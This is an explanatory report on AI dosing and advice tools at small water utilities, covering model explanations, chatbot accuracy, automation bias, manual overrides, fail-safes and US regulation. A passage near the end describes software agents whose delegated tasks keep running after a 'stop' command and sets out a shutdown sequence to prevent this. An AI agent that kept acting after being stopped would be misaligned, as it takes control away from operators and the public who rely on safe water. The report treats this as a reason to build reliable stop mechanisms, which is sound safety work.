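Helm and colleagues explained their chlorine model's predictions with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method divides the difference between the model's average output and today's output among the inputs. Suppose a dosing tool recommends 2.0 milligrams per litre on average and 1.6 today. Given only today's analyser reading, it would have recommended 1.7, and given only today's water temperature, 1.8. If the analyser reading comes first, it accounts for a cut of 0.3 and the temperature for the remaining 0.1. If the temperature comes first, each accounts for 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives 0.25 for the analyser and 0.15 for the temperature, which add up to the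 full cut of 0.4. With more inputs, the software averages over more orders.

Suppose an operator in the worked example sees such a chart just after the residual reading on the screen has risen to 1.2. The chart would correctly show that the model lowered the dose mainly because the reading was high, but the actual residual was not high. An operator who accepted the lower dose because of the chart would be worse off for having seen it. A more careful operator could use the chart to decide which instrument to test first.

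Explanations were more useful to the Georgia researchers, who used them to spot the model's reliance on non-causal operating parameters. NSF says the software lets users see how each input affects the prediction. But the researchers could take their time over an unexpected result and build another version of the model. An operator who sees an unexpected bar in a chart has to decide quickly whether it reflects a harmless correlation or is a reason to reject the dose, and the chart does not show which.

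No published study seems to test whether explanations help water operators catch bad recommendations. Neither Helm and colleagues nor NSF mentions trying the charts on operators. In a simple experiment, researchers would show operators the readings and recommendations from 40 past days, with faults planted in ten of them, and give explanations to half of the operators. They should count both the faults the operators caught and the good recommendations they rejected. Until somebody does this, a utility would be unwise to accept an explanation screen as a substitute for a hand-held test.

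### How accurate are chatbots on water questions?

Chatbots have improved quickly at water engineering. When a team of engineers gave 100 water industry problems to three leading chatbots in 2023, the chatbots got fewer than 10 percent right. In a 2025 test, a language model ran pipe network simulations to answer plain-language questions, and its accuracy ranged from 56 to 81 percent.

*Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), mainly by researchers at Tsinghua University, covers a wider range, with 4,000 multiple-choice questions in nine subfields. Ten large commercial models answered 74 to 80 percent correctly, compared with 41 to 68 percent for six small open-source ones. The gap matters to a utility that wants to keep its data off the internet, because it could run only the small models on its own computer. Multiple-choice questions also make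 the task easier than it would be at a plant, where the model would not get a list that includes the right answer.

Legal questions seem to be harder. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) tests language models on environmental law enforcement. In its municipal sewage category, 27 combinations of model and settings scored between 30 and 62, with GPT-5.5 at the top. Having the model reason at length before answering raised GPT-5.5's score from 57 to 62 but lowered Grok 4.3's from 52 to 47. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested and may well score higher. Still, a clerk who asks a chatbot whether a late sample counts as a violation should also look up the rule.

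Specialised training can improve a small model. In *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built BioWater, a model small enough to run locally. In one test, models and human experts saw two versions of a research abstract, one with altered findings, and had to pick the original. BioWater and the general model it came from were right 88 to 92 percent of the time, while 30 experts averaged about 77 percent and guessing would score 50 percent. This shows that a small model can learn a lot about a narrow field, but recognising a plausible research finding is a different skill from working out why a residual dropped overnight.

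Operators need to know more than a chatbot's overall accuracy, because a chatbot that does not know an answer does less harm if it says so than if it gives a wrong one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge in fields such as engineering, health and law, measures this with a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, even though Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks that model second for factual accuracy.

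The most accurate model may therefore not be the safest one to ask. In the October version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68 percent of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it got about 22 percent of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 percent imply that it got about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong. When the models did give an answer, Fable 5.1 was wrong roughly one time in four, compared with one in 14 for Carbon.

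These rates probably overstate how often an operator would see errors in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most questions about pumps and chlorine are presumably easier than the ones that remain. A chatbot that searches the plant's manuals may also do better than one working from memory. But the test does not cover questions that contain a wrong reading. An operator who types in a residual of 0.8 when the true value is 0.4 may get a well-reasoned answer based on the wrong value.

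The simplest check is to ask the chatbot for its calculation, redo it by hand, and read any rule or manual it cites. A second chatbot's answer is weaker evidence, because the two may have learned from much of the same text and will receive the same readings. If the chatbots disagree, the operator knows to look further, but they could agree and both be wrong.

### Checks that one person can keep up

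A small utility cannot audit a model, but one operator can check a fair amount. The table lists checks for a chlorine tool at a plant that somebody visits every day. The times are rough estimates.

| Check | How often | Time | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a dose before looking at the tool's | Daily | 1 minute | A recommendation that is far from normal |
| Compare today's readings with the limits of the training data | Daily | 1 minute | Unfamiliar water |
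| Do a hand-held chlorine test beside the analyser | Daily | 5 minutes | A drifting analyser |
| Compare the dose and implied chlorine demand with last month's | Daily | 1 minute | Slow drift, or a changed model |
| Mark the chemical tank and calculate the feed | Weekly | 5 minutes | A faulty pump or flow meter, or slow drift |
| Test the residual at the far end of the pipes | Weekly | 25 minutes, with the drive | A target that ignores the pipe network |
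| Re-enter the ten saved days | Monthly | 15 minutes | A changed model |
| Read back through the log of disagreements | Monthly | 20 minutes | Errors that recur in certain conditions |

Together these tasks take about an hour and a half a week. A careful operator already does much of this work, as Joe did in 1995. Choosing a dose first, checking the limits, making the monthly comparison and doing the two monthly jobs would add about half an hour a week, so a tool has to save more than that to save the operator any time overall.

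Operators should test more often when the river rises, because chlorine demand can then change within hours and a single morning test is not enough. The model's training data probably also contains the fewest examples of these conditions. Repeating the hand-held test every two or three hours during a flood would take perhaps half an hour over a working day.

The log only needs the date, the dose the tool recommended, the dose the operator used, the hand-held test result and a few words about the water. Without it, the operator cannot count the checks that found no problem, notice a slow decline in the dose or show the vendor when something changed. The log also gives the next operator a record of how the water behaves, which would help even if the utility stopped using the tool.

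An operator who has time for only one check in the morning should do the hand-held test, because it measures the water directly and does not rely on the analyser or the model. If the result differs from the reading on the screen twice, the operator should set the dose by hand until somebody has cleaned and recalibrated the analyser.

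## Will the operator override the tool when it is wrong?

The usual advice in the water sector is to keep a person in charge of any tool that affects treatment. WEF's *Water-AI Nexus Unveils New Insight Report and Launches AI 101*, for example, recommends "keeping humans firmly in the loop". How much this protects the water depends on whether the operator notices a bad recommendation in time, has a working control to override it, and has both the authority and the willingness to use that control.

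All four conditions are harder to meet at night, for example when a closed-loop tool starts cutting the chlorine dose at 11 p.m. and the only operator is at home, 20 minutes away.

| Condition | How it can fail at night | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing in time | The alarm appears on a screen in an empty building | An alarm that phones the operator, then a second person |
| A working control | The remote link is down, or the tool overwrites the value the operator enters | A hand switch at the plant that staff have tested |
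| Authority | The person on call is a trainee who thinks only the manager can switch the tool off | A written rule that whoever is on call may do it |
| Willingness | Overriding means a 40-minute round trip, and blame if the tool was right | A policy of not blaming staff for a cautious override |

If each of the four conditions held on 90% of nights, independently of the others, all four would hold on about 66% of nights (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

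Karl (2026), in *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?*, recalls a similar night in 2003 at a small utility, with no machine learning involved. A tank's level sensor had drifted, so the pumps kept running and the tank overflowed. SCADA displayed an alarm on a screen nobody was watching, and Karl, then an operator in training, found out when a homeowner phoned about a roaring sound. The controls worked, but the two newest people at the utility had to decide how long the pumps could safely stay off, and neither knew. They stopped the overflow and set a temporary cut-off. Engineers then took more than six weeks to work out the right level. Karl now runs a company that sells software for preserving operators' knowledge, and so has a commercial interest in the story, but the fault was not unusual.

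Paying somebody to watch the screen all night would not have been a good solution. In *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on automated process plants, Bainbridge (1983) cites research showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. An audible alarm is needed instead, and for a dosing tool it must have its own sensor, because an alarm that relies on the tool's faulty analyser would not sound. Bainbridge also notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so a log of doses helps only if the operator compares the entries.

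### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a computer. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that signaled when to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

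Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which some students had a computer aid and others did not. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six false prompts. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65 percent of the false prompts, although the correct information was on the same screen.

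These students underestimated the aid. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. An operator who says they distrust a tool may therefore follow it anyway.

The aid still improved the students' overall score. By Skitka's averages, students with the aid gave about 83 correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly, about 11 more than students without it. On the 12 events where it failed, they gave about 6 fewer. The aid would have done more harm than good if a mistake on those 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on the other 88. The difference could easily be that large at a water plant, because a night of under-treated water is much worse than a day of slightly too much chlorine.

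Professionals make the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes a simulator study in which airline pilots received a false engine-fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, and later said in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covers automation bias and complacency, which roughly means checking an automated system less than it needs. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that both occur when people have several tasks at once, that they affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training cannot eliminate them. According to the abstract, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This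 describes a small-town operator's whole job, since someone repairing a burst main, for example, has little attention left to check a chlorine dose that is probably fine.

Skitka also tested remedies on 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Neither adding a second person nor displaying the word "Verify" with each prompt reduced either kind of error. Telling students that they must check the prompts had no clear effect. Students who had been taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six false prompts, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A short lesson on automation bias is therefore worth including in a vendor's training session, but it is unlikely to solve the problem.

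A sense of responsibility may help more. In the first experiment, students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Mosier, Skitka and Heers similarly found that pilots who felt accountable for their own performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to create this feeling had no significant effect, so adding a line to a job description may not create it either. People who are already careful may also be more likely to feel accountable.

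The percentages probably don't apply to water plants, because the tasks differ. Students had about ten seconds to respond to a gauge, while a water operator usually has hours. But the students could check a prompt by glancing across the screen, whereas the operator may have to drive to the plant. The students also had gauges that were always right, and they saw a dozen failures in a little over an hour. A dosing tool might fail a few times a year, which gives the operator much less reason to keep checking.

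A lecture hosted by NASA summarises research finding that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. By that reasoning, a closed-loop dosing tool needs better safeguards than an advisory one, even if both use the same model.

### Losing the skill to take over

An operator may notice a bad dose and still be unable to choose a better one. Bainbridge argued that this is likely when automation handles the routine work, because manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching an automated plant, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also usually take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal operation.

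An operator who is out of practice could misjudge chlorine dosing. Suppose water takes 40 minutes to travel from the chlorine pump to the analyser. A practised operator raises the dose once and waits, but one who is no longer used to the delay may raise it again after ten minutes because the reading has not moved, then find far too much chlorine an hour later and cut the dose too far.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator woken by an alarm at 2 a.m. doesn't get that time. A phone screen showing the last 12 hours of doses, residuals and turbidity would help more than one showing only current values.

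Bainbridge's essay is about process plants, which are closer to waterworks than cockpits are, but it argues from other people's studies and does not measure how quickly skill fades. A more recent medical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), examined experienced doctors in Poland. After their centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so other changes could explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a video is also a different skill from choosing a chlorine dose. Still, the study suggests that skilled people can get worse at a job while using AI.

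Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. At a small plant, dosing by hand one morning a week might be more realistic, with the operator on site and ready to test the water. Newton (2026), in *Building The Augmented Operator*, also recommends simulating events such as high turbidity after a storm. The operator can do this on paper with records from an old flood, choosing each dose before looking at what happened next. Newton also suggests comparing the tool's recommendations with jar tests, in which the operator stirs different coagulant doses into beakers of river water and sees which beaker clears best. Doing these tests also keeps the operator able to choose a dose without a model.

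These exercises matter most for new staff. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

### Rejecting good advice

Operators can also override a tool too readily. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual, even though the automated system may have done the job better.

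Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied this behaviour in five experiments with more than 2,300 participants in total. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students had done from information in their applications. Some first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a cash bonus, which was a dollar for each of ten predictions that came close enough.

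In five experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human forecasts. The model was more accurate in all five, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. At a water plant, one bad recommendation during a trial could lead an operator to abandon a tool that is still better than guessing.

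*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), however, found that people often prefer algorithmic advice to human advice. The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it fail. An operator could then follow a tool too readily when it is new and too rarely after its first obvious mistake.

Dietvorst and colleagues made participants choose one method for all ten predictions. An operator in advisory mode can accept Monday's dose and reject Tuesday's, which probably makes it easier to keep using an imperfect tool. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up paper by Dietvorst, supports this with its finding that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output slightly. A dosing tool could let the operator change a recommendation by up to 0.1 milligrams per litre without rejecting it.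 The participants were also mostly students and online workers predicting things they had no experience with. An operator with 20 years on the same river has better reasons than they did to disagree with a model.

*The Augmented Operator* (Dhanasekar, Meeker and Karmous-Edwards, 2026) describes seasoned operators as understandably sceptical of algorithms that contradict their experience without a clear reason. That sounds plausible, but the paper's source for it is a general article on interactive machine learning, not a study of water operators.

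### Operators' trust at larger plants

Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* reports how often operators at several American plants accepted a tool's advice. At Woonsocket, Rhode Island, they initially followed about 40 percent of recommendations for a chemical that removes phosphorus. In Vancouver, Washington, operators accepted more than 70 percent of the recommended doses for another chemical as staff gained confidence. In Pima County, Arizona, they accepted 90 percent of recommendations for air blowers and nearly 100 percent of those for disinfection. The plant cut its feed rate for the disinfection chemical by 49 percent without breaching its permit.

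Two engineers at Jacobs, a large engineering company that appears to have installed the tools, wrote the article. They say operators trusted the tools because they could trace recommendations to their own plant's records, could decline any of them, and had regular calls with the team behind the models. At the Woodland-Davis Clean Water Agency in California, operators asked for and got a choice between two ways of optimising treatment. These are sensible practices, but the article has no comparison plants, so it cannot show which of them raised acceptance.

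None of the plants with a stated size is small: they treat between 2.8 million and 28 million gallons a day. Even the smallest treats about 11 times as much as the 250,000-gallon-a-day plant in the earlier chlorine example. Most are wastewater plants, where a bad dose pollutes a river instead of going straight to people's taps. A one-operator utility may also struggle to find a vendor willing to call regularly about a small account.

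A high acceptance rate is also not evidence of good oversight, because it could mean either that the tool is excellent or that operators have stopped checking. The tool in Wilmington, Delaware, sends operators eight recommendations a day, or 2,920 a year. If one percent were bad, operators who accepted everything would follow about 29 bad recommendations a year. To show which explanation is right, the plants would have to report how many recommendations were bad and how many of those the operators rejected. The article gives neither number.

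Acceptance rose at these plants as operators gained experience with the tools, whereas Dietvorst's participants became less likely to choose a model after seeing it perform. This may be because the operators could decline individual recommendations, or because they rarely got an exact score for each one. Wilmington's bacteria results take one to three days, and a passing result does not show whether a different dose would have been better. The article may also have left out projects that went badly.

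### A veteran, a recruit and the same tool

Whether an operator should override more often or less often depends partly on how good the operator's own choices are. Suppose that a tool recommends a bad dose on a share *p* of days. The operator catches a share *c* of the bad recommendations and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the good ones. Whenever the operator substitutes another dose, it is bad with probability *e*. The share of days with a bad dose is then:

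*p*(1 − *c*) + *e*[*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The table uses invented figures for a tool that is wrong on 2 percent of days.

| Who decides | Own doses that are bad (*e*) | Bad advice caught (*c*) | Good advice rejected (*f*) | Bad days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | – | – | – | 7 |
| Veteran alone | 3% | – | – | 11 |
| Veteran with tool | 3% | 80% | 5% | 2 |
| Recruit alone | 15% | – | – | 55 |
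| Recruit with tool | 15% | 30% | 20% | 16 |
| Recruit who tests the water before rejecting advice | 15% | 80% | 2% | 3 |

*Illustrative figures, assuming one dose a day.*

The recruit does much better with the tool than without it, but would do better still by never overriding it. Similarly, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Karl cites found that people working with AI generally did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The experiments did not involve water plants. In the example, the recruit can solve the problem by checking the water before rejecting the tool's advice. Telling recruits simply to trust the tool would leave nobody to catch the seven days when its advice is wrong.

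Dhanasekar and colleagues also think that AI can help junior staff do more advanced work sooner, and cite the Jerry chatbot as an example of expert advice for small systems. Two of the three have worked on the project behind the chatbot, so they are not neutral. Even with such help, a recruit has to practise choosing doses, or the 15 percent error rate may never improve.

An operator who rejects a good recommendation and adds more chlorine than necessary wastes money and may create more by-products, while one who follows a bad recommendation to add too little can let microbes through. A small utility could therefore let a new operator raise the chlorine dose within set limits without asking anyone, but require a hand-held test and a phone call before lowering it. This rule would not work for coagulant, because too much of it, like too little, can leave the water cloudy.

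### Building the override into the plant

Since even a careful operator will miss some errors, the plant needs limits that work when nobody is paying attention. *AI Guardrails #3*, a framework for utilities by Bochman, a consultant at the engineering firm West Yost, recommends a physical maximum feed rate for any chemical that an AI tool influences. At the plant in the chlorine example, a pump that can deliver at most 6 pounds of chlorine a day cannot raise the dose above about 2.9 milligrams per litre at normal flow. At half the flow, the same pump could raise the dose to 5.8 milligrams per litre, so its speed also has to vary with the flow.

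A maximum dose doesn't prevent underdosing, but the integrator can also program a minimum into the PLC, outside the model and where the vendor can't change it. In the chlorine example, the faulty analyser led the tool to cut the dose to 1.6, which halved the true residual to 0.4. With a minimum dose of 1.8, the true residual would be 0.6 and the screen would show 1.0 instead of the normal 0.8. The water would be safer, and an alarm could detect the high reading. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it, and a minimum dose partly prevents this.

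Hard limits can also block good advice. If a flood raised the chlorine demand to 2.4 and the PLC capped the dose at 2.6, the residual would fall to 0.2. The operator therefore needs a way to change the limits on site and should review them before the wet season.

A rate limit restricts how fast the tool can change the chlorine dose. If the PLC allows a drop of only 0.05 an hour, a cut from 2.0 to 1.6 takes eight hours, so a fault that starts at 11 p.m. does not have its full effect until 7 a.m. The same limit on increases would be dangerous. If demand rose by 0.8 in four hours, the dose could rise by only 0.2, and the residual would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The PLC should let the dose rise faster than it falls. A rate limit also won't stop slow drift. If an analyser drifts by 0.02 a day, the dose changes too slowly to reach the limit, and only the minimum dose would stop the decline.

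The plant also needs a fail-safe state that it enters automatically when the tool, the sensor or the connection fails. The tool can send the PLC a signal every minute, and if several are missing, the PLC can return to a dose that the operator approved in advance. Keeping the tool's last dose would be riskier because that dose may have been part of the problem. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Many small groundwater systems could shut down for a night, since a tower like Braham's holds about two days of water, but the PLC would have to check the tank level first.

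Each chemical pump should have a local switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto". In the "hand" position, the pump should run without any command from the PLC. The operator can test the override by entering a slightly different dose, leaving the tool connected for an hour, and checking that the dose has not changed back. Bochman also advises utilities to get a contractual right to override and disconnect the tool, and to keep advisory tools separate from the control system.

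Stopping a software agent is more complicated, because it may have several tasks under way. At DC Water, an agent in the personnel department now handles outreach to lists of people from start to finish, according to AWWA's *An AI series* (2026). A January column in Water Online (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that emails vendors for quotes on pipe, compares the prices and drafts a purchase order. If a utility let an agent schedule pumps, it might queue a start for 2 a.m., when electricity is cheap. An operator who pressed "stop" at midnight would need to be sure that the pump would not still start at 2 a.m.

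A "cancelled" label may mean only that the main program has ended, while tasks it handed to other programs keep running, according to AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026), the notes to a podcast for software testers. The notes describe a shutdown sequence that withdraws the agent's permissions, cancels the main task and then the delegated ones, blocks further changes to stored data, and collects evidence that everything has ended. Water Online's November column *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* applies the same requirement to utilities.

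After a stop, the PLC should also reject the agent's commands to equipment that moves water or chemicals, including commands already in the queue. Switching a pump to "hand" protects that pump but doesn't cancel an email or purchase order waiting on the vendor's server. A utility can test the stop command safely by having the agent schedule a text message to the operator's phone, pressing "stop", and checking whether the message arrives.

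## What does the law ask of a small utility that uses such a tool?

American drinking water law mostly regulates the water and leaves the utility to decide how to treat it. The limits in the Safe Drinking Water Act bind the utility, with no exception for bad advice from software. If a model recommends too little chlorine and the operator follows it, the utility, not the vendor, has broken the rule. The utility might recover some money under its contract, but terms like Hach's could limit this to a year's fees.

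Few rules mention models. The table shows who must act under the main rules and whether a small utility gets different treatment.

| Rule | Who has to act | Does small size matter? |
|---|---|---|
| US contaminant limits and treatment rules | Utility | Same limits, but fewer chlorine readings at 3,300 people or fewer |
| US capacity requirements | States, which then assess utilities | No threshold |
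| US risk assessments and emergency plans | Utility | Compulsory only above 3,300 people |
| Wisconsin's rule on unattended plants | Utility | No threshold |
| State rules on lead-pipe models | Utility | Small utilities have less data to meet them with |
| Montana's law on AI in infrastructure | Utility | No threshold |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Vendor and utility | No exemption, but lower maximum fines for some |
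| CISA's guidance on AI | Nobody, as it is voluntary | No threshold |

### The same limits, with fewer readings

The House committee behind the 1974 Act wrote that standards "should be achievable by large metropolitan water systems", as Humphreys notes. Small systems have to meet the same standards with far fewer staff.

Small utilities can get some legal relief, but none that would excuse a dosing mistake. If EPA can find no affordable technology that meets a limit, a state may grant a small system a variance, which lets it use a treatment that falls short of that limit. By 2022 EPA had found affordable technology for every limit, so no system could get this kind of variance. Variances also do not cover microbes. An exemption gives a system more time to comply, up to nine years for those serving 3,300 people or fewer, if the delay poses no unreasonable health risk.

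How often a utility must measure its chlorine depends on its size. Under the federal Surface Water Treatment Rule, the chlorine residual in water entering the mains may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. Systems serving more than 3,300 people must measure it continuously. Smaller systems may take samples by hand instead, from one a day for those serving 500 people or fewer to four a day for those serving close to 3,300. If a tool underdosed from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., it could break the four-hour limit without a 9 a.m. sample showing it. However, hand samples avoid the problem of a drifting analyser.

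A breach of the limit is also a late warning. In the earlier example of an analyser that drifts by 0.02 a day, the true residual takes 30 days to fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and the utility stays within the limit until then.

### Who has to show capacity?

The legal test of technical, managerial and financial capacity mainly binds states, though it sounds as if it should cover a utility's software. In 1996 Congress told states to make new water systems demonstrate capacity and to adopt a strategy for helping existing ones. A state that refused would have lost 20 percent of its annual federal grant for water loans. Humphreys reports that every state set up a programme, so EPA never withheld the money. States face the same penalty if they don't run programmes for certifying operators.

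An existing utility is most likely to face the capacity test when it wants to borrow. States generally may not lend from the federally supported fund to a system that lacks the capacity to keep complying, unless the loan would fix the problem and the owner agrees to run the system differently. A town that buys a dosing tool from its operating budget does not trigger this review. If the town borrows to rebuild its plant and the tool comes with the new controls, the state can ask who will oversee the tool.

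### The 3,300 threshold

Community water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, write an emergency response plan, certify both to EPA and review them every five years. The assessment must cover "electronic, computer, or other automated systems", according to the Congressional Research Service, and a dosing tool would naturally fall under that heading. For smaller systems, both documents are voluntary. By Humphreys's counts, 9,450 systems must comply and about 40,000 are exempt. More than half of those 9,450 serve 10,000 people or fewer, so they count as small utilities here. EPA offers them a risk assessment checklist for small systems, which includes a table of cybersecurity practices.

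According to the Congressional Research Service, the threshold exists because a failure at a larger system would affect more people and because larger systems can better afford security specialists. But the duty has not guaranteed good planning even at larger systems. In 2024 EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements. EPA may have chosen systems it suspected, so the rate among all larger systems could be lower.

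One federal grant programme, for protection against natural hazards and cyberattacks, also has a threshold and is open only to systems serving 10,000 people or more. Congress has authorised cybersecurity assistance for systems of all sizes but has not specified any money for it.

### What inspectors look at

Routine inspections called sanitary surveys could cover the utilities that have no duty to assess their risks. The primacy agency (usually the state) visits a community water system and reviews everything from its source to its operators' licences. EPA's *Sanitary Surveys* gives the usual interval as three years, or five for systems with an outstanding record.

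In March 2023 EPA issued a memorandum that interpreted existing rules as requiring states to evaluate the cybersecurity of control equipment during sanitary surveys. EPA also offered free training and a guide to doing the reviews, according to WaterISAC's *EPA Unveils Action Plan to Add Cyber Reviews to Sanitary Surveys*. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in court, and AWWA and the National Rural Water Association joined them. They argued that EPA had skipped the legal procedure for making a new rule and had stretched the sanitary survey beyond what the Act allows. A federal appeals court put the memorandum on hold that July, and EPA withdrew it in October before the court had decided the case. Whether EPA could impose the same duty through a properly made rule is still unsettled.

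The memorandum was about security, so inspectors following it would not have tested whether a model gave good advice. State inspectors who know wells and chlorine may also know little about networks. But an inspector would have visited every small utility every few years with a reason to ask who could connect to the controls. In July 2026, attackers got in through internet-exposed controllers that an inspector might have found by asking this.

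EPA's latest advice to inspectors, a checklist added in August 2026 to its *Guidance Manual for Conducting Sanitary Surveys of Public Water Systems* (1999), does not mention automation, software, vendors or cybersecurity. The checklist is voluntary (Water Online, *EPA Issues New Checklist To Help States Proactively Strengthen Drinking Water Systems*, 2026) and covers "systemic issues", meaning problems that could eventually stop a utility from delivering safe water. The closest items concern uncalibrated monitoring equipment, missing procedures, and operators who cannot comply without assistance. The checklist also lists plants that lack process control equipment or procedures, or do not use them. An inspector could therefore mark a plant down for having too little automation, but nothing in the checklist prompts inspectors to check whether anyone understands the automation already in use.

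An inspector could still ask about a dosing tool, because EPA describes its examples as incomplete. The checklist also covers whether written procedures exist for every area of operation and whether staff use them. A utility with a tool but no instructions for running the plant without it would do badly on that item.

### Rules for plants that run unattended

Some of the most relevant rules predate machine-learning tools. They apply to plants that run while nobody is there, as many small ones do for most of the day. Regulators from ten states and Ontario publish joint design standards, which many other states also use. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012) includes a policy on unattended plants that treat river or lake water. (The current edition dates from 2022, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards*.)

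Under the 2012 policy, staff must be able to run all the treatment equipment by hand. A major alarm must shut the plant down, and the plant may not restart itself. A certified operator must be on standby within a reasonable distance at all times and visit at least once a day. Before the state gives final approval, the utility must run the system for at least six months with an operator on duty and test each critical part.

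These are recommendations unless a state adopts them, but Wisconsin has a similar, binding rule. The Wisconsin Administrative Code's *Unattended water treatment plant operation* covers plants that treat for acute contaminants, which can make people ill quickly. It requires these plants to have manual override of every treatment function, daily visits, standby operators, and an alarm if the chemical feed leaves its desired range. Utilities that use surface water must also complete a six-month demonstration and give the state a list of the alarms that occurred during it.

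Neither text has a size threshold or mentions models, and both leave some gaps for a closed-loop chlorine tool. The feed alarm would catch the cut in dose to 1.6 milligrams per litre in the earlier example only if somebody had set its lower limit above that. The daily visit would catch it only if the operator did a hand-held test, which neither text specifies. Six months of daily checks with no bad doses would still be consistent with an error rate of about 1.6 percent, or six bad doses a year. The vendor could refit the model the day after approval, since neither text requires a new demonstration when the software changes.

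The board's policy on pre-engineered plants, which are factory-built units suited to small systems, puts more of the burden on the seller. It calls for full manual override, training from the manufacturer or contractor at start-up and afterwards, and contract terms that protect the utility. A state that treated a closed-loop tool as part of the plant could ask the tool's vendor for the same.

### Models that look for lead pipes

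Regulators have addressed models most directly in the search for lead pipes. MassDEP's *Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling Guidance for Evaluating Unknown Service Lines* (2025) explains that federal rules require utilities to list the material of every service line, including the part on private property. The next full version of this list, the baseline inventory, is due on 1 November 2027, according to a draft fact sheet by EPA (2026). Where records are missing, a model like Flint's can estimate which lines are lead. EPA (2025) called such models a "complementary tool", and in August EPA (2026) encouraged utilities to use AI for this.

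Some states set conditions on the use of these tools. A New Mexico utility that decides to use a probabilistic model must get the state's approval for a workplan (New Mexico Drinking Water Bureau, 2024). In Massachusetts, MassDEP rejects models trained on other utilities' data and may require a long-term plan to confirm the predictions by other methods.

The ban on borrowed data makes sense, because one town's building history is a poor guide to another's pipes. But it is hardest on small utilities, since a village may have only 30 verified lines to train a model on, where a city may have thousands. If the village cannot add its neighbours' data, it will probably have to dig or inspect instead, though that may be the better method for a system with only a few hundred lines.

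EPA's August fact sheet also gives an example of validation in which a water system inspects a random 20 percent of its service lines, finds no lead, and takes this as confirmation that it has none. This is too confident, because if ten of the system's lines were lead, the inspection would have about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing all ten. The chance would fall below 5 percent only with 14 or more lead lines.

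Similar conditions would suit a dosing tool. A state could ask for a plan before the utility starts using it, evidence from the utility's own water, and later confirmation by another method. The utility would have to keep repeating that confirmation because the right chlorine dose can change every day, unlike a pipe's material, which a single dig establishes.

### Montana's law

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mostly limits government restrictions on computing, but it also requires a reasonable risk management policy for any critical infrastructure facility controlled in whole or in part by a "critical" AI system. The deployer, meaning whoever uses the system, is responsible for the policy, so a utility with a closed-loop tool would have to write it rather than the vendor.

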